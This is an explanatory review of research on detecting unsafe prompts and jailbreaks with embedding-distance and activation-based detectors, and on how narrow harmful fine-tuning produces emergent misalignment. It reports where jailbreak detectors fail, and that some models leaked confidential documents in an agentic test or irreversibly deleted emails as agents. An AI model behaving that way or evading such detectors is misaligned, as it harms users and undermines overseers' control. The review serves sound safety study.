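*Trust The Typical* presents a detector called T3. Its developers gathered about 40,000 safe prompts from public datasets of instructions and questions, such as Alpaca and Dolly, and ran each one through three text encoders, which are networks that turn a text into an embedding. In each of the three embedding spaces, T3 uses four statistics to compare a new prompt with the $m$ safe reference prompts.

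The first two put a ball around each reference prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. These balls are small where safe prompts are dense.

- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one of the balls, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of balls that contain the new prompt, divided by $km$.

The other two use a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts.

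- Recall is the share of reference prompts inside this ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the ball contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

With three encoders, this gives 12 numbers per prompt. The developers then fit a density model to these numbers for safe prompts, using either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine (SVM). A prompt whose combination of numbers is rare among safe prompts gets a high score. The table gives some results for the SVM version.

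| Harmful texts | AUROC | Reported false positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest (prompts near the border of safe and unsafe) | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The figures in the last column look more like the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe ones pass than the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, which is how the paper defines the column. In one test with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, the reported rate for the Gaussian version was 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. If so, T3 catches 98% of the OffensEval tweets and 41.5% of the HarmBench requests at a false positive rate of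 5%.

The strong results also depend on the encoder. When the researchers repeated the OffensEval test with larger encoders, the 2.0% figure rose to about 40%.

Recall and coverage have a different problem, because they depend on which other prompts are in the test. Suppose we compare 1,000 new prompts with 20,000 reference prompts, using $k = 5$. Around an ordinary new prompt, a ball just large enough to include five other new prompts also contains about 100 reference prompts. But if half the new prompts are abusive tweets, the ball around a tweet may reach five other tweets before it reaches any reference prompt, which gives the tweet a recall of zero and makes it stand out.

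A single abusive tweet among 999 ordinary prompts has no such neighbours. Its ball must grow to include five ordinary prompts, and by then it also contains roughly 100 reference prompts, so its recall looks normal. Harmful prompts are rare in real traffic, so recall and coverage would probably help much less there than in the tests. Without recall and coverage, the rate in the last column was 21–35% on four test sets, compared with 0.1–1.6% for the full method.

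### Recognizing the source instead of the harm

In most of the T3 experiments, the harmful texts came from a benchmark and the safe ones from the developers' own collection. The OffensEval texts are tweets, which look nothing like instructions to a chatbot, so a detector that only recognized tweets would score almost perfectly on that benchmark. The experiment included no harmless tweets to test for this. T3 also detected prompts that broke human resources rules with an AUROC of 0.998, but the safe prompts in that test were general instructions, not ordinary questions about leave or hiring.

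A detector could easily pick up a prompt's source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, using features from inside a language model, could identify the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Removing this information doesn't solve the problem, because it overlaps with information about safety. After the researchers removed the 16 most revealing directions from the model's activations, detection of malicious prompts improved by 21 percentage points on one unseen dataset and fell by 34 on another.

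*Dataset identity, not novelty* (2026) finds the same confusion in detectors tuned on examples of unfamiliar data. Researchers usually test these detectors on new examples from the same unfamiliar dataset used for tuning. When the test examples came from an unfamiliar dataset excluded from tuning, most of the reported gain from tuning disappeared.

Training on labelled harmful prompts doesn't avoid the problem either. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers that read a model's internal activations were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but 15 to 99 percentage points less accurate on other datasets.

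*Trust The Typical* does include a fairer test. OR-Bench contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming enough to make some models refuse. The researchers fitted T3 to 3,500 of the harmless prompts and tested it on other prompts from the benchmark. The SVM version had an AUROC of 0.934, which is decent evidence that embeddings capture something about harm and not just the source of a text.

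The result was very different on HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired answers in which people preferred one to the other. The researchers treated the preferred answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method they tried scored about 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the data, since many preferred answers contain profanity and the paired answers have nearly identical embeddings. But the embeddings of an honest and a dishonest email to a supplier can be just as similar.

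### Features from inside the model

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, measure distance inside the language model itself. They read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, at the last token of its own response. They then convert these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations $a$ as a much longer list of features $z$, most of which are zero for any one text:

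$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E a + b_E), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

Here $\hat a$ is the network's reconstruction of the activations from the features. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes active features. Each feature is meant to represent one recognizable concept, whereas a single activation helps represent many.

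With 16,384 features, the space is larger than before, and distances in large spaces tend to be uninformative. But similar texts activate mostly the same features. In Llama 3 8B, 22 directions covered 90% of the variation within a typical cluster of safe examples, compared with 72 for all the safe data together. The simpler of the team's two detectors, FreqMask-KM, uses this structure as follows:

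1. Convert the activations for the safe training examples into features.
2. Sort the examples into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each example to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its examples.
3. Keep the set $M$ of features that are active in the most safe examples, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model, and ignore the rest.
4. For a new input, find the nearest cluster centre, $\mu$.
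5. Add up the differences from that centre over the kept features, and flag the input if the total is above a threshold:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_j|.$$

The safe data had about 206,000 examples, including mathematics, code, general instructions, the harmless parts of two of the test benchmarks, and the model's own refusals of HarmBench attacks. A detector can therefore rely less on a text's source than in most of the T3 tests. The table gives average AUROCs over three kinds of unsafe data. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

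| Model | FreqMask-KM | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 |

At a false positive rate of 5%, FreqMask-KM caught 26–68% of unsafe examples and the probe caught 88–96%. The probe was trained on the same kinds of harm that appeared in the test, so its lead would probably shrink on new kinds of harm.

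Chen and colleagues also used unsafe data to tune FreqMask-KM. They chose the number of clusters and features for each model by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to calculate. The choice matters a good deal for some models. On Ministral, using 100 clusters instead of 50 lowered the AUROC from 0.914 to 0.768.

The score comes from the end of the response, so it can reflect whether the model refused or complied. This makes it closer to a detector of bad behaviour than a score for the prompt alone. But like the perplexity of an answer, it can't be used to identify a risky situation before the model responds.

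### Harmless data from two new domains

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the detector responds to novelty or to harm. They added two kinds of harmless data that were new to the detector: about 10,000 descriptions of everyday situations to complete, from HellaSwag, and about 44,000 ordinary requests for help, from HH-RLHF. Both should score high if the detector responds to novelty and low if it responds to harm.

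The table shows how well FreqMask-KM ranked unsafe examples above harmless ones, both familiar and new. It also shows the share of new harmless examples flagged at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar harmless ones. "After" means after calibration with a few labelled examples.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | New harmless data flagged before | New harmless data flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
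| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% |

Before calibration, the detector did worse than guessing on three of the six models. It had seemed to detect harm in the first experiment because nearly all the unfamiliar data there was harmful. When some of the unfamiliar data was harmless, its score mostly measured novelty.

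For the calibration, the researchers labelled 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, or roughly 3,100 and 540 examples, and added half of the familiar safe examples. They then adjusted the score separately in each cluster $c$:

$$g(x) = a_c\, s(x) + b_c.$$

They chose $a_c$ and $b_c$ to predict the labels and, for clusters with few labelled examples, kept them close to values shared across clusters. Suppose a new harmless text scores 10 in one cluster and an unsafe text scores 6 in another. If calibration subtracts 8 from every score in the first cluster and adds 1 in the second, the scores become 2 and 7, so the unsafe text now ranks higher.

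This works because the unsafe examples and the new harmless ones are concentrated in different clusters. On each model, half of the unsafe examples fell in two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell in one to three other clusters. Calibration can raise scores in regions where harm is common and lower them where the new harmless data lies. It can also reverse the score within a cluster, which is useful because every model had some clusters where unsafe examples lay closer to the centre than safe ones.

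So a model's features do contain information about harm, but distance from the safe data isn't enough to find the harmful regions without labelled examples. With only roughly ten labelled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM had AUROCs between 0.730 and 0.892. A company whose detector suddenly flags everything from a new customer could label a few of those prompts and probably remove most of the false alarms.

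However, the calibration examples came from the same two harmless domains as the test examples. The adjustment may have learned to recognize HellaSwag, much as a detector can learn to recognize tweets. A third harmless domain with no labelled examples could cause the same false alarms.

### Why do two papers disagree about Mahalanobis distance?

*Trust The Typical* (T3) reports that older distance methods "fail catastrophically", while Chen and colleagues found Mahalanobis distance competitive with their own method. In the T3 experiments, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.272 on AdvBench, so a harmful request was closer to the centre of the safe data than a randomly chosen safe prompt about 73% of the time. Many AdvBench requests are short, plain instructions, and the safe data contains many stranger texts.

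The findings most likely disagree because the teams took their measurements in different places. The T3 team used a general text encoder to embed only the prompt, and a harmful request can be an ordinary sentence. Chen and colleagues used activations from the end of the model's response, and an answer that explains how to make a weapon differs from a refusal even if the request was plainly worded.

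The safe data differed as well. Chen and colleagues included harmless examples from BeaverTails and ToxiGen, along with the model's own refusals, so their safe data covered sensitive topics. The choice of texts can change the result even within one paper. In a separate demonstration in *Trust The Typical*, Mahalanobis distance separated 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 safe ones with an AUROC of 0.944.

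Part of the disagreement is about standards. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Mahalanobis distance caught only 26–64% of the unsafe examples at a false positive rate of 5%. That is competitive with other methods trained on safe data, but many developers would call it inadequate. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

### How many alarms are correct?

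Benchmarks contain far more unsafe prompts than ordinary traffic does. If a share $b$ of prompts is unsafe, and a detector catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

On Gemma 4 26B, the best detectors trained without unsafe labels caught about 64% of unsafe examples at a false positive rate of 5%. If one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, such a detector would catch about 64 of the 100 unsafe prompts in a set of 100,000. It would also flag 5% of the 99,900 safe prompts, or 4,995. Only 64 of its 5,059 alarms, about 1.3%, would be correct.

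Better detection would hardly change this. The supervised probe caught 94% of unsafe prompts on the same model, which raises the share of correct alarms to only 1.8%. Fewer false positives would help much more. If the detector still caught 64% of unsafe prompts, it could flag only about one safe prompt in 1,560 for half its alarms to be correct.

Whether it is enough for 1.3% of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after an alarm. A system that blocked every flagged prompt would block 78 legitimate requests for each unsafe one. But flagged prompts are about 13 times as likely to be unsafe as prompts in general, so the detector could still be useful for choosing which prompts get a slower, more careful check. If one prompt in ten were unsafe, 59% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

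### Real users and new attacks

The 5% in that calculation holds only while harmless prompts resemble those used to set the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this fails on prompts from real users, using jailbreak detectors on four older chat models. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts, and flags patterns that are unusual for harmless ones. The researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts that real people had typed to a chatbot, depending on the model. At a false positive rate of 27.2%, only 0.2% of alarms in the calculation above would be correct.

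Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but on Llama 2 it also cut the average share of attacks caught across 12 families of jailbreaks from 96.5% to 57.0%. At a stricter limit of 1% false positives, no detector that used a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

Some near-total failures don't show in these averages. One family of attacks, SAA, adds a specially chosen string to a harmful request. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts when the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. A high AUROC allows this. If every attack scores above 92% of harmless prompts and below the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, but that threshold catches none of the attacks.

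A simple perplexity score over short stretches of the prompt caught all SAA prompts on three of the four models, even at the 1% setting, because these prompts contain very odd text. But across all 12 families, the same score caught at most 25% of attacks on average at the 5% setting. Most of the other attacks use fluent language.

The choice of reference prompts also changed which attacks MTK could detect. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its malicious reference prompts with ones resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%. On Mistral, the same change lowered average detection of the other 11 attack families from 47.2% to 9.5%. More reference data near one kind of attack can make a detector worse at finding others.

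None of the attackers in this study adapted to the detectors, and people who build inputs against a particular detector can often defeat it.

Attacks also change over time, even when no one is targeting a particular detector. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on labelled examples from the first month and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it weekly on its own predictions kept the miss rate at 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. The detector would mislabel a completely new kind of attack, and retraining would then reinforce the mistake.

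For such attacks, Piet and colleagues tested a prompt's effect on the model instead of its similarity to earlier prompts. They separated a suspected jailbreak from the question it carried, attached it to several known harmful questions, and checked whether the model answered them. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. However, it caught some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed.

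## Does distance from the training data predict where a trained value appears?

On average, distance from the training data predicts where a trained value appears, at least for harmful fine-tuning. When researchers fine-tuned language models on narrow sets of harmful examples, the models later behaved worst on prompts close to those examples in embedding space. The pattern is strong across groups of prompts, probably much weaker for single prompts, and almost absent between different wordings of the same question. The fine-tuning in these experiments was harmful and the models' earlier values were mostly good, so the models behaved more safely on distant prompts.

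### Emergent misalignment

In the first known case of emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned a chat model on programs with security holes, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad bad behaviour disappeared, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. Since the code was the same, the apparent reason for writing it must have affected what the model learned.

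Other narrow datasets have a similar effect, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data answered 168 prompts from other domains, eight times each. They gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

Even these models answered most prompts acceptably, but some prompts were much riskier than others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question.

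### Measuring distance before the harmful training

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by four researchers at the University of Chicago, tests whether distance explains which prompts are risky. They used six chat models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four harmful datasets (insecure code and the three kinds of bad advice), in twelve combinations. The experiment had five steps:

1. Take 2,000 prompts that people had typed to chatbots and have a small model answer them under instructions to act evil. Keep the 822 prompts where its answer scored above 50 on a 100-point scale of evilness, because these leave room for a harmful answer.
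2. Before any harmful fine-tuning, run these prompts and the training prompts through each model. Record the activations $a(x)$ in a middle layer at the last token of each prompt.
3. Average the activations of the training prompts to find their centre, $\mu$, and compute the cosine distance of each of the 822 prompts from it:
$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{a(x)\cdot\mu}{\lVert a(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$
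4. Fine-tune the model on the harmful data, let it answer the 822 prompts, and have GPT-5.4 score each answer for evilness.
5. Sort the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and average the evilness scores in each group.

Across the twelve combinations, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. Before the harmful fine-tuning it was −0.07, so prompts near the harmful data were not already more likely to get evil answers. Two open models from OpenAI, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, also showed the negative correlation. The correlation was weaker for the larger model after training on insecure code, which had made that model only slightly evil.

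This is the most direct evidence that a distance measured in advance can predict how a model will behave, not just whether its input is new.

### From groups of prompts to single prompts

A warning system has to judge one prompt at a time, but the figure of −0.73 describes group averages, which hide much of the variation between prompts. Suppose evilness falls in a straight line with distance, and single prompts scatter evenly around that line. Averaging $n$ prompts divides the variance of the scatter by $n$, so a correlation of $r$ between single prompts becomes

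$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/n}}.$$

With prompts in groups of 20, a correlation of only −0.23 across single prompts is enough to produce −0.73 across groups. At −0.23, the prompt closer to the training data in a random pair would get the more evil answer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of that scatter is measurement error, so the true relation is probably stronger. Each evilness score came from a single answer, and the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human scores on a sample of 200 answers. However, the researchers inflated the result by reporting the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, which they could identify only after seeing the evilness scores. This choice doesn't account for the whole result, because many other layers showed the same pattern.

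The type of distance can matter more than the layer. When the researchers used straight-line distance on a Gemma model trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign. The prompts' activations pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.99, but varied widely in length. Straight-line distance therefore measured mostly length, and prompts with longer activations happened to get more evil answers. A developer who had chosen this distance in advance would have monitored the wrong prompts.

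Zhang and colleagues provide evidence about single prompts. They did not average across questions, but they collected 50 or 100 answers to each one, which reduces the noise. They fitted a regression to predict each question's alignment score after harmful fine-tuning from the model's activations on that question before the fine-tuning. On held-out questions, the regression explained 20–50% of the variation in scores, a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.7. So the activations contain useful information about single prompts, but the regression had to be fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, whereas distance can be measured without any scores.

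Zhang and colleagues also tested a possible mechanism. They measured how much of a test prompt's activation lay along the main directions of the training prompts' activations. When this overlap was greater, fine-tuning changed the test prompt's representation more similarly to how it changed those of the training prompts. At the last token of the prompt, overlap explained 26–84% of the variation in this similarity, depending on the layer and the number of directions, while overlap with random directions explained less than 5%. This helps explain why harmful training would affect nearby prompts most, although a similar change in representation doesn't always lead to a harmful answer.

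### Is it distance, or the kind of prompt?

Closeness to the harmful data might be a proxy for some other property of a prompt, so the Chicago researchers checked how open-ended each prompt was. A request to translate a sentence leaves the model little freedom, while a request for advice leaves it a lot, including the freedom to give a harmful answer. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness could explain part of the correlation. For insecure code, open-endedness was not strongly linked to closeness, yet distance still predicted evilness.

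In another control, the researchers made models evil without fine-tuning, by instructing them to act evil or by showing them eight examples of evil answers. They then measured the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure code across all 2,000 prompts.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to act evil | Shown evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
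| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

Only fine-tuning gave a consistent pattern. The researchers conclude from this that emergent misalignment isn't a general switch to an evil persona (a character the model imitates). The Olmo result weakens this argument a little, because telling Olmo to act evil produced as strong a correlation as fine-tuning did. Olmo's correlations may partly reflect that prompts closer to the insecure code are easier to answer in an evil way.

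Two papers provide evidence for the persona explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, attributes the effect to features inside the model that represent misaligned characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a small set of persona directions that exist before the harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

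These interventions are stronger causal evidence than a correlation, but they don't rule out a role for distance. Harmful training might strengthen a bad character that the model had already learned, while closeness to the training data determines how likely a prompt is to elicit it. But distance alone can't explain the security-course result, because what the model learned depended on why the code was there.

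The format of the training data matters too. The Chicago researchers rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content. For example, they turned a question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation into a function for the model to complete. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. This fits the distance explanation, since the test questions were ordinary chat questions, and code looks less like those than advice does. It also suggests that honesty trained in chats might have less effect when the bookkeeping model fills in a payment form.

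### Different wordings of the same question

Distance from the training data fails to predict where a trained value appears when prompts differ in wording but not in meaning. The Chicago researchers reworded eight standard test questions or added random tokens to the end of them. Adding tokens had a surprisingly large effect. The evilness scores for different versions of the same question spanned an average of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model.

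Distance could hardly predict which versions would get the worst answers, so the researchers fitted a direction in activation space instead. Let $x_i$ be the original model's activations for prompt $i$, averaged over its response, and let $y_i$ be the fine-tuned model's evilness score on that prompt. With $\mu$ now the average of the same kind of activations on the training data, the direction $v$ is the one that minimizes

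$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((x_i-\mu)^\top v - y_i\big)^2 + \alpha\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The first part rewards accurate predictions of evilness on the 822 prompts. The second part keeps the direction from fitting noise, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The predicted evilness of a new version is $(x-\mu)^\top v$.

A direction can separate prompts that are the same distance from the centre. For example, two prompts one unit from the centre on opposite sides have equal straight-line distances, but their projections on the line through them are +1 and −1. The table gives each measure's correlation with evilness, which should be strongly negative for a useful distance and strongly positive for a useful direction.

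| Model and harmful data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical advice | Tokens added | −0.06 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical advice | Reworded | −0.23 | +0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Tokens added | −0.10 | +0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Reworded | −0.03 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Tokens added | −0.12 | +0.75 |
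| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Reworded | +0.07 | +0.33 |

The fitted direction is clearly better, but the researchers needed the finished model's evilness scores on hundreds of prompts to find it, so it isn't a forecast made before training. A developer could still use this method after fine-tuning by testing the model on some prompts and predicting its behaviour on others. Unlike a density alarm, the method would then be a detector trained on examples of failure.

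Distance could probably show that supplier emails as a group are far from the bookkeeping model's training chats. But if two suppliers ask the same question in different words and the model lies to only one, distance probably wouldn't show which.

### What is left where new training doesn't reach?

The Chicago results suggest that distance measures how far the effects of new training reach. Beyond that reach, the model's earlier tendencies remain, whether they are good or bad. A simple model makes this clear. Let $b_{\text{old}}$ be the rate of bad behaviour before the new training, $b_{\text{new}}$ the rate that the new training teaches, and $s(d)$ the strength of its effect at distance $d$, between 0 and 1:

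$$b(d) = \big(1-s(d)\big)\,b_{\text{old}} + s(d)\,b_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose the strength is 0.9 for a near prompt and 0.1 for a far one. If harmful training teaches a 60% misbehavior rate to a model that used to misbehave 2% of the time, the model misbehaves on 54% of near prompts and 8% of far ones. If good training teaches a 2% rate to a model that used to misbehave 40% of the time, the model misbehaves on 6% of near prompts and 36% of far ones. The distances are the same in both cases, but misbehavior is more common near the data after harmful training and far from it after good training.

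A developer who knows only that a prompt is far from the alignment data can't tell whether the prompt is dangerous. The same is true of networks that fall back on a default when an input is far from their training data.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining still affects which questions a model answers badly after harmful fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared harmfully fine-tuned models with the same models just after pretraining, before they had learned to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The two versions' harmlessness scores were weakly correlated on two large sets of questions, with an average correlation of about 0.30.

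The simple model leaves out two complications. First, how far new training generalizes can change as training continues. Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment usually increased as a model fitted its narrow data more closely, so a longer training run may affect the model's responses to prompts that a shorter one doesn't.

Second, new training can damage earlier values without teaching bad ones. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even these answers caused some broad misalignment, although less than the most downvoted ones. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 14B on secure code, and its rate of unsafe answers to attack prompts rose from 40.75% to 47.85%. Insecure code raised the rate less, to 45.40%. Developers therefore can't assume that harmless-looking data will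 leave a model's values intact.

### Does the result carry over to good values?

The Chicago experiments did not train good values into models, and they used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which might spread a value differently.

The closest test with good values is by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to be helpful but not safe, and more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for the broad models, but only harassment or only illegal acts for the narrow ones.

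In Del Pinal and colleagues' experiments, the effects of narrow safety training spread well beyond its subject. Even the worst narrow model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. The narrow models were still less safe than the broad ones, which fits the idea that the effect weakens with distance from the training data. But the researchers sorted prompts by type of harm and did not measure that distance, so the results support the idea only roughly.

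Another result from the same study shows that a distance between prompts leaves out the answers a model was trained on. The researchers trained separate models on answers based on four ethical outlooks, including consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (following moral duties) and virtue ethics. The training prompts were the same for each outlook, so any distance computed from prompts alone would have been the same.

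Nevertheless, the models generalized differently. After broad training, models with those three outlooks did about equally well at refusing to spread misinformation. After narrow training that excluded misinformation, the consequentialist models did worse than the other two groups. The models also generalized the outlooks themselves. For example, the narrowly trained consequentialist models agreed more with utilitarian statements than with deontological ones.

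Training in good values can also have bad side effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to follow a constitution, a written set of values or rules. None of them showed extreme emergent misalignment, but a judge found subtle misalignment in 15.0% to 40.5% of their answers, depending on the type of rules. The figure for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was 1.0%. Some of these answers were only politically sensitive, so the rates overstate clear failures. But in a separate agentic test, two of the trained models sent confidential documents to an outside address, while gpt-oss-20b declined.

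Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. An earlier note from their project on predicting such effects, *may research note*, covers nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies and not affirming delusions. Similarity between activations correlated at 0.32 with the side effects of training on each prohibition. Training a different model and using its results as the prediction gave a correlation of about 0.63, so activation similarity, which takes less compute, captured a useful part of what was predictable.

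The note leaves open whether values learned in chats carry over to agents. It mentions models that learned in chats to hold back when unsure, but irreversibly deleted emails when they worked as agents. Repairs may have the same limit. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning that removes misalignment in chats can fail to remove it in other settings. These cases fit the idea that good training has a limited reach, but nobody has yet repeated the Chicago distance measurements on them.

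### Other ways to predict what a model will learn

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed greatly in how they misbehaved, so a single evilness score doesn't show which value failed.

The harmful directions inside models also differ between training datasets. In the Chicago experiments, the misalignment directions of Olmo models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%. A prompt's closeness to some harmful dataset therefore isn't enough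 to predict the model's behavior, because the kind of harm depends on the dataset.

Other researchers have tried to predict changes in behaviour from the whole dataset, including its answers. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) uses an AI auditor to read the data. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compares data with representations of values inside the model. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng et al., 2026) measures whether a model groups moral concepts as people do. The scores below can't be ranked against each other because the methods measure different things.

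| Method | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from harmful prompts | Which groups of prompts get evil answers | Correlation of −0.73 |
| Average activation of the data (Wang and colleagues) | How often a model states a particular preference | Right direction in 3 of 4 cases on one model |
| AI auditor and regression (Chen and colleagues) | Which failures become more common | AUROC of 0.801 |
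| Match between data and values (*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*) | Which values become stronger or weaker | Mostly positive correlations |
| Similarity to human moral categories (Li and colleagues) | How often attacks on a model succeed | 86% of the variation within one training run |

Wang and colleagues use a centre much like the one in the Chicago experiments, but they add it to the model instead of measuring distances from it. They average the activations $h$ of the training data and add a multiple of this average to the model's activations as it answers a test question:

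$$\tilde a = a + \alpha h.$$

If the model's answers change, the method predicts that training on the data would change them in the same direction. The researchers tested this on data that seemed harmless but gave models hidden preferences. Training raised the rate at which Qwen3 14B named the panda as its favourite animal from 13.4% to 30.0%, and the method predicted 25.8%. For Ronald Reagan as favourite leader, the rate rose from 9.4% to 98.4%, but the method predicted only 22.0%. For New York City, the method predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. The researchers also chose the best result from a range of values of $\alpha$, so the predictions look more accurate than they would if made in advance.

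Chen and colleagues built the largest test, with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster has to estimate the probability that fine-tuning on a dataset will make a failure clearly more common. Their method uses four signals:

- how often that failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning experiments
- how consistently the data pushes towards that failure, according to an AI auditor
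- how strongly the data pushes towards its most likely failure, whichever that is
- how often the model already shows the failure before fine-tuning

A logistic regression combines these four signals into a probability. In a test on the five most capable models and datasets not used to fit it, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.801. AI models asked directly for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so some did no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when given the same four signals, but its probabilities were much less accurate than the regression's.

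The regression relied almost entirely on the third signal, so it seems better at recognizing data that will cause trouble than at identifying the kind of trouble. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they removed suspicious examples from an ordinary chat dataset before training, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the improvement was within the margin of error. The forecasts cover a whole dataset and don't identify which prompts will trigger a failure.

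*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows 265 values through the real alignment training of Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developers published all their data. Safety-related values became stronger during training on example answers, then weaker during training on preferences between answers.

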